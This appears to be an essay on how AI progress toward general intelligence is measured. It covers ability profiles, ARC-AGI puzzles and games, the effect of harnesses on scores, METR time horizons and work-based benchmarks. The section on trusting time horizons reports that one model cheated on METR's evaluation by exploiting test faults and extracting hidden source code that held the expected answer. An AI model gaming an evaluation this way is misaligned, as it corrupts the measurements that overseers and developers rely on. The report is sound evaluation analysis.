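Another problem with strict averages is that they depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the separate sounds in words. Fourati takes a geometric mean within this ability too, weighted by the points available, which lowers the score from 60% to about 1%. Fourati reads this as a sign that the original scores were inflated. But a person with no sense of rhythm can still follow a conversation, and if any ability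 is divided finely enough, most people will score zero on some part of it.

Fourati is right that a sum can hide a crippling weakness, but a different average won't necessarily measure its effect reliably. That would require experiments to find out how much each weakness limits the rest of the system. It is better to report the whole profile alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They say that they provide the total for convenience and that other weights would be reasonable.

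### A profile measured against people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not calculate a total score. They also object that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning, for example, but we can't tell from that what share of adults it outperforms.

Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). Two others, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it for every faculty.

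The protocol has three steps.

1. **Test the system on many tasks for each faculty.** The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. Developers should not have seen them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. **Give the same tasks to people.** The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree. They should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.
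3. **Draw the profile.** For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is. Some of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which may not measure what they are supposed to, and some from the system, which can give very different answers to the same question.

A system that scores below the median person in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten does at least as well as half the people sampled in each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

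This is much better than a single total, but so far it is only a design, and the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Also, once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise any further, however much the system improves.

### The missing tests

The protocol needs good tests, but few exist for half of the faculties. Burnell and colleagues identify the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Perception, problem solving and world knowledge are better covered, but many of the good tests are public, so models may have been trained on them.

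To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a data-science contest website, in March and April 2026. Entrants designed tests for the five faculties and tried them on leading models.

Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions in a DeepMind hackathon. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its two designers, describes two sets of games. The first is a set of simple farming games in which the player spends each turn gathering resources or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes plan. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In the second set, the player must work out which creatures beat which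 in battle, and then notice when this changes.

These games seem to test planning and flexibility. But the human comparison consisted of five people, who found the battle games trivial. This shows that the games are not unreasonably hard, but five people are far too few to place a model on a distribution of human scores.

Metacognition is harder to test, because a model's statement that it is 80% sure may have little to do with how it acts. zxsimon considered a betting game in which the model answers or abstains and stakes money on its decision. Its confidence can be calculated from the stakes, assuming it rationally maximises its expected winnings. Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested seven models on 100 metacognition items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53.

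GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. It is an opinion piece that also recommends software products, so it is weak evidence that the complaints were right. Even if they were wrong, the winning entries would still need the independent checks that the protocol requires.

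In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts about everyday matters. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the aim is to find out whether a model gets the questions right every time and not just once. A second competition offers $50,000 for tasks that the leading models still fail. Reliability bears directly on the uncertainty in step three, since a model that solves a problem on one attempt in three does not have the ability in the sense that a person usually does.

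### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory groups skills into abilities based on how people differ. Recognising speech and hearing rhymes belong together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. These skills may not go together in machines, which learn differently and from different material.

The published scores suggest that categories of human mental ability often do not suit AI systems. GPT-5 gets full marks for transcribing speech but none for handling the separate sounds in words, which would be a very strange combination in a person. GPT-4 got none of the 28 points for visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound, mainly because it handled only text. These apparently separate weaknesses are largely one missing feature counted several times, and much of GPT-5's improvement came from adding it.

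Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test of human-level ability has to start from human abilities. Burnell and colleagues reply that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. They therefore assess only what a system can do, as Morris and colleagues did. For memory, they avoid the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, because it describes mechanisms of the human brain, and ask how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately.

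A list of human mental abilities can serve as a checklist for whether a machine can do everything a person can, and its items need not correspond to parts of the machine. But a high score for "reasoning" does not by itself show that the system will also do well on kinds of reasoning that nobody tested. A century of data supports that inference for people, but machines need separate evidence, starting with whether their scores on different tests rise and fall together.

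### When a tool supplies the missing ability

A language model that cannot store memories can keep notes in a file, and one that invents facts can search the web. A score of zero on an ability may not matter if the model has a tool that makes up for it, since people also rely on diaries and reference books.

Hendrycks and colleagues think it matters whether a system has an ability or works around the lack of it. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to give a model a very long text, such as all the code for a project, in place of long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another is to let the model search for facts, which helps if they are written down somewhere but does not give the model a memory of its own dealings with a particular person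 or project.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the system with its tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory. As a partial remedy, they would give the people in the comparison the same tools.

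So the same product could get a zero for memory from one group and a respectable score from the other. The second approach seems better for judging how close a system is to AGI, provided the test is demanding enough. Asking for a fact from yesterday's conversation is too easy, because the system can find it by searching a file. A better test would be to teach the system a job over several weeks and see whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the beginning. If it can improve using only notes and search, the missing memory no longer matters much. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about contortions, the system will fail, and that result won't depend on any assumption about what counts as real memory.

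### From a profile to useful work

Neither group claims that high scores on these abilities predict how much work a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle when interacting with people. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

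As zxsimon notes, decades of research connect people's test scores with success at work, but there is little such research for language models. One reason to expect a weaker connection for models is that their abilities can be uneven. An employer who sees an applicant's good test score can assume many other abilities, such as remembering last week's instructions, but a model with a good score may lack abilities that nobody thought to test. The score may also be too low, because a model's performance depends on how the tester words the instructions, and the model might not use its full abilities.

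A profile also leaves out much that matters for alignment. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, to other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems.

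## Testing whether a system can learn something new

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do when tested, but not how much training it needed or how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that tests should measure these two things, because developers can raise a system's skill at any particular task by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge.

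Developers can give a program skill at a task in two ways. They can work out how to do the task and write the solution into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, but then the intelligence involved is the engineers'. They can also supply data. For example, a program could use a table that lists a huge number of situations in a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar one and copy the move. With enough data it could master the game, but it would be useless at anything else.

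Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. The system had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill can easily mislead us about a machine's intelligence because it is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have a general ability to learn, which they could have used on something else. A chess program may lack this ability. Chollet concluded that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the skill is learning a broad range of new tasks.

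### Chollet's measure

Chollet's full formula for skill gained relative to built-in knowledge and experience averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task it simplifies to

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\frac{S\times G}{P+E}$$

$S$ is the skill the system reaches, weighted by how much we value that skill. The other three quantities are all relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

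- $P$, prior knowledge, is the share of that program that the system effectively contains before training.
- $E$, experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times is charged for it ten times.
- $G$, the unfamiliarity of the task, is the share of the program that is still missing after combining the system's prior knowledge with the simplest solution that worked perfectly in training. If that solution also works in the final test, $G$ is zero.

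Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a new game, so $S=1$ for both. Both have the same prior knowledge, $P=0.1$, and the game's unfamiliarity is $G=0.6$. Learner A learns it quickly, with $E=0.3$, and scores $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Learner B needs many repetitions, with $E=1.1$, and scores $0.6/1.2=0.5$. They would tie on a test of final skill, but A is three times as intelligent by this measure.

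Now suppose B's developers write 90% of the solution into it, so that it needs hardly any practice. $P$ rises to 0.9 and $E$ falls to, say, 0.1. But $G$ is at most 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution is still missing. B's score falls to 0.1 or less, even though it plays just as well as before.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet offered the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he limited it to tasks that matter to people, because he thought human ability was quite specialised.

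Oddly, a system that could already do everything would score close to zero on this measure, since it would have nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept can be reduced to it. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

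A test based on this idea needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and that nobody can practise for. It should assume only knowledge that both people and machines can be expected to have. Chollet took his list of such knowledge from developmental psychology: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small numbers can be counted and compared, and shapes have positions and directions. He ruled out language, and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

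The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called **ARC-AGI-1**. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new first grid and must build the second, working out its size and getting every cell right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

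**ARC-AGI-2**, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, states that at least two of them solved each one.

**ARC-AGI-3**, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the solver sees a 64-by-64 grid of up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to learn what its actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. The score compares how many actions it uses on each level with how many people needed the first time they played. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

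ARC Prize, which runs the tests, often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. This means every task is solvable by some people, but an average person would score much lower. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3's public games.

### How the scores changed

These are scores on hidden tasks except where marked:

| Date | Test | System | Score |
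|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | 20% |
| Early 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best available | about 34% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 (public puzzles) | GPT-5.2 with software by the start-up Poetiq | 75% |
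| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness |

The test's early history is the best evidence that it measured something other benchmarks missed. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best score rose only to about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the test's second version. Overcoming this weakness took a change of method. The best score jumped at the end of 2024 with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

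o3's success did not show that it could learn new things as people do. Its higher score took 172 times as much computation as the lower one. A few months later, the version that OpenAI released to the public scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although the format was the same.

A system does not have to be general to score well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, though only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored about 36% on ARC-AGI-2. These networks cannot hold a conversation or do bookkeeping. So although a very low score on these tests is good evidence that a system lacks an ability, a high score is weaker evidence that it is generally intelligent.

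### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from running the same model with different harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. The choice of harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

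In July, OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders trace much of this to the official harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

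We should be careful about explaining low scores. In May, ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the findings as reasoning errors. They may well have been, but a model that keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning will also appear to reason badly.

The case for testing the model with a minimal harness is that it allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a more elaborate harness can contain the developers' own solution. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. Part of that gain came from rerunning low-scoring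 games at a higher setting and keeping the better result. But much of it presumably came from supplying the model with a good method for learning games that people had worked out, which is prior knowledge in Chollet's terms. ARC Prize excluded hand-built aids of this kind from its official test because they had helped earlier AI systems win at Go and Dota, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage without such aids.

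Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system because that is what people will use. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that removes it measures a system nobody uses. Removing it also makes the comparison with people strange, since the human testers kept their memories between moves.

It helps to ask whether anyone designed the software for the test. Keeping past reasoning and condensing long conversations are general features of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and they contain no knowledge of puzzle games. An assessor who wants to know how close a system is to AGI, or how dangerous it might be, should count them as part of the system and use the 99.9% score. When developers write software for the test, they deserve some of the credit for the score. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions,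 but even the ranking depends on which setup is used. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, at 81.2% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both results, which is the right policy.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is half right about Astra. The harness raised the score, but the model also did much better than its predecessor under either condition. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning retained, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones.

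A system's score often cannot be credited to any single part of it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with a freely available model, one graphics processor and no internet access. The system records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it plays. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

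### Learning faster than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human data comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The median for each level includes only people who finished it, which if anything understates Astra's lead over ordinary people.

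ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do. When testers let it run code, it wrote its own tools. For one maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

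In 2019 Chollet compared deep learning models to the lookup table, and said that only a test of how well they generalise, not high skill, could show that they were different. Astra's result is the kind of evidence he asked for, and it strongly suggests that the comparison doesn't describe current systems.

Counting actions covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it measures experience within the game, $E$, but leaves out prior knowledge, $P$. Before its first move, Astra had been trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including a lot about puzzle games. $P$ includes only knowledge relevant to the task, so Astra's knowledge of how games tend to work would count against it, but its knowledge of poetry would not. Chollet originally advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which would rule out every large language model.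 Astra needs fewer moves than people to learn a new game, but nobody knows whether it is the more efficient learner once we count what it learned beforehand.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a score close to the maximum would not prove that a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games cover a small and tidy part of that. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with vague instructions, colleagues who change their minds, and mistakes that come to light months later.

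A model's notes also last only for the game it is playing, so a perfect score does not show that it can build up skill over weeks. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was delighted that Astra builds them. But he called their robustness the key question and expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

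Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark needs statistical evidence of how well success on it predicts success at real tasks. ARC Prize has suggested that recent AI proofs in mathematics draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. This is reasonable, but mathematics has fixed rules and clear goals, so the proofs are weak evidence of ability at messier work.

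### Are the goalposts moving?

Critics of AI scepticism complain that whenever a machine passes an intelligence test, someone says the test never measured intelligence and writes a harder one. The ARC series looks like an example. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3's success, ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

ARC Prize can reply that each version had a stated target. ARC-AGI-1 tested whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule instead of recalling a familiar one. ARC-AGI-2 made this harder for the new reasoning models, and ARC-AGI-3 added exploring and choosing a goal, which puzzles with worked examples can't test. The replacements were also predictable. ARC Prize (2025) said at the launch of version 2 that AGI would arrive when nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and by March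 2026 it had planned yearly versions up to the fifth. It also called Astra's result meaningful progress instead of explaining it away.

I think this reply mostly succeeds. But if the organisers choose tasks because current systems fail them, a score near zero at launch is partly a product of that choice and is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. How quickly systems catch up is better evidence. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, The Decoder described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated after one year, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. Some of this speedup is because developers now work hard on these particular tests, as the title of The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) suggests, though hidden games limit how much they can gain that way.

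ARC-AGI-4 will be harder to defend on these grounds. It targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. If most people could not do these tasks either, the test would no longer measure abilities that are easy for people and hard for AI, and failing it would not show that a system falls short of an ordinary human mind.

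## Measuring the work a system can do, and reading the trend

An employer considering an AI system for a job would want to know how large a piece of work it can finish, which a perfect score on short, tidy games does not show. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the size of a piece of work by how long people need to do it. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The chart of time horizons has become one of the most influential pieces of evidence about AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

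### How a time horizon is measured

Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
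2. **Run the AI system on the same tasks,** six times each.
3. **Fit a curve** that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic one:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

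Here $p$ is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable system has a higher $\alpha$. The slope $\beta$ determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At $p=0.5$ the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less.

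### The latest figures

In September 2026 Huxiu reported that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. The 12-hour figure almost certainly belongs to a different model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours as METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the same figure. In May, four months before Astra came out, METR stopped adding models to the version of its chart that included this estimate. The 70-minute figure is presumably also for Opus 4.6.

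| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week (new set of tasks) |

METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on version 1.1, because the test has too few tasks that long. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

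METR therefore added much longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

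### Why nobody should quote a 99% horizon

For many jobs, a system that fails half the time is not much use. It's tempting to extend the curve to 99%, and two points are enough to do it. With 50% at 720 minutes and 80% at 70 minutes,

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(720/70)}=\frac{1.386}{3.363}\approx0.412$$

At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and $\ln 99$ is 4.595. The 99% horizon is therefore $4.595/0.412\approx11.15$ doublings below 12 hours:

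$$t_{99}=\frac{720}{2^{11.15}}\approx0.32\text{ minutes}$$

A system that can do half of all jobs that take a person a day and a half would be dependable only for jobs that take about 20 seconds or less.

This number is very unreliable. Two points determine a curve with two unknowns, so they can't be used to test whether the curve has the right shape. Extrapolating to the 99% horizon also magnifies small errors. If the 80% horizon were 100 minutes instead of 70, the 99% horizon would be about a minute, three times the current estimate.

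The shape is doubtful in exactly the region the calculation crosses. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require a different test. METR (2026) estimated in January that it would need about 300 very diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, which is more than the 228 in all of version 1.1. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98% and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at high reliability to do the same.

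### How far to trust the level and the slope

The 50% horizon also has problems. METR had no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

Cheating is a growing problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which it cheated.

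Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, varied how the human times were treated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

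An error of that kind would shift a forecast date by only a little over four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks are longer than their recorded times and the true growth is faster.

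A steady slope still doesn't show that ability is growing exponentially. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. No unit of AI progress represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. The shape of one chart is therefore not enough to call a change in ability a "leap" or a "plateau". It is safer to say that the *length of software tasks* AI systems can do has grown exponentially.

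### Paid work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original data no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but METR has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

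*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People compare what the agent delivers with the professional's work, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's result to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months, AI went from failing almost every project to matching the professional on about two in five.

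Paid projects have the advantage of coming from clients who wanted the results, rather than from people designing tests for machines, and they include whatever awkward requirements those clients had. An agent also gets no credit for nearly finishing a project, so it has to combine its skills, which a profile of separate abilities does not test.

The index also omits the large part of the economy that never appears on freelance sites. Freelance projects have a brief and an end, which an employee's work often lacks. The score also excludes the time needed to check the agent's work. If an agent succeeds at 41% of projects but the client can't tell in advance which ones, someone competent has to inspect all of them. The agent may then save a lot of work or very little, depending on how long an inspection takes.

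Other tests closer to real jobs give less impressive results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

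*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

This is a serious objection to reading the METR chart as a forecast of office work. It is a weaker objection to the chart itself, because METR warns against that reading and expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates converted from another index, not METR's measurements. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark, it would be 18 months behind. Whether it does improve as fast matters more than the current gap. Naam reports that OpenAI's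 internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October, but four months is a short period, so this comparison is worth tracking for longer.

### Checking a trend before extending it

Two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring the horizon from a working week in September 2026 to 160 hours, roughly a working month, by about April 2027. Extending the trend this way is easy, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) asks whether the public evidence can support such a forecast.

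Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data were not good enough. The resulting audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, chosen because they were important or needed for the analysis. Of the 62, 35 are open-weight, meaning that users can download the model, and the other 27 are closed. Three of the audit's findings bear directly on forecasts.

**Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.** All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon. Most closed systems had a horizon but no compute estimate, and no closed system from 2026 had a compute estimate. A forecast of how much ability ten times the compute would add therefore rests on seven closed systems, none from 2026. Forecasters can avoid this problem by plotting horizons against release dates, as METR does, but they can't use that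 trend to predict what would happen if developers increased compute more slowly.

**One measurement program, METR's, supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) that Costa collected.** Costa calculates that the evidence is about as varied as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Each new METR result makes the trend line look more certain, but all the results share the same tasks and human completion times. If these contain an error, adding models won't average it out. The 73% describes only Costa's collection, and it reflects too little work by other groups rather than a fault in METR's.

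**Two versions of METR's test do not fit together neatly.** Seven systems had horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. Costa fitted

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon})=a+b\,\log_2(\text{old horizon})$$

The value of $b$ was 1.206, so a doubling of the horizon on the old test corresponds to a factor of $2^{1.206}\approx2.3$ on the new one. If the new version had made every horizon longer by the same percentage, $b$ would be 1.

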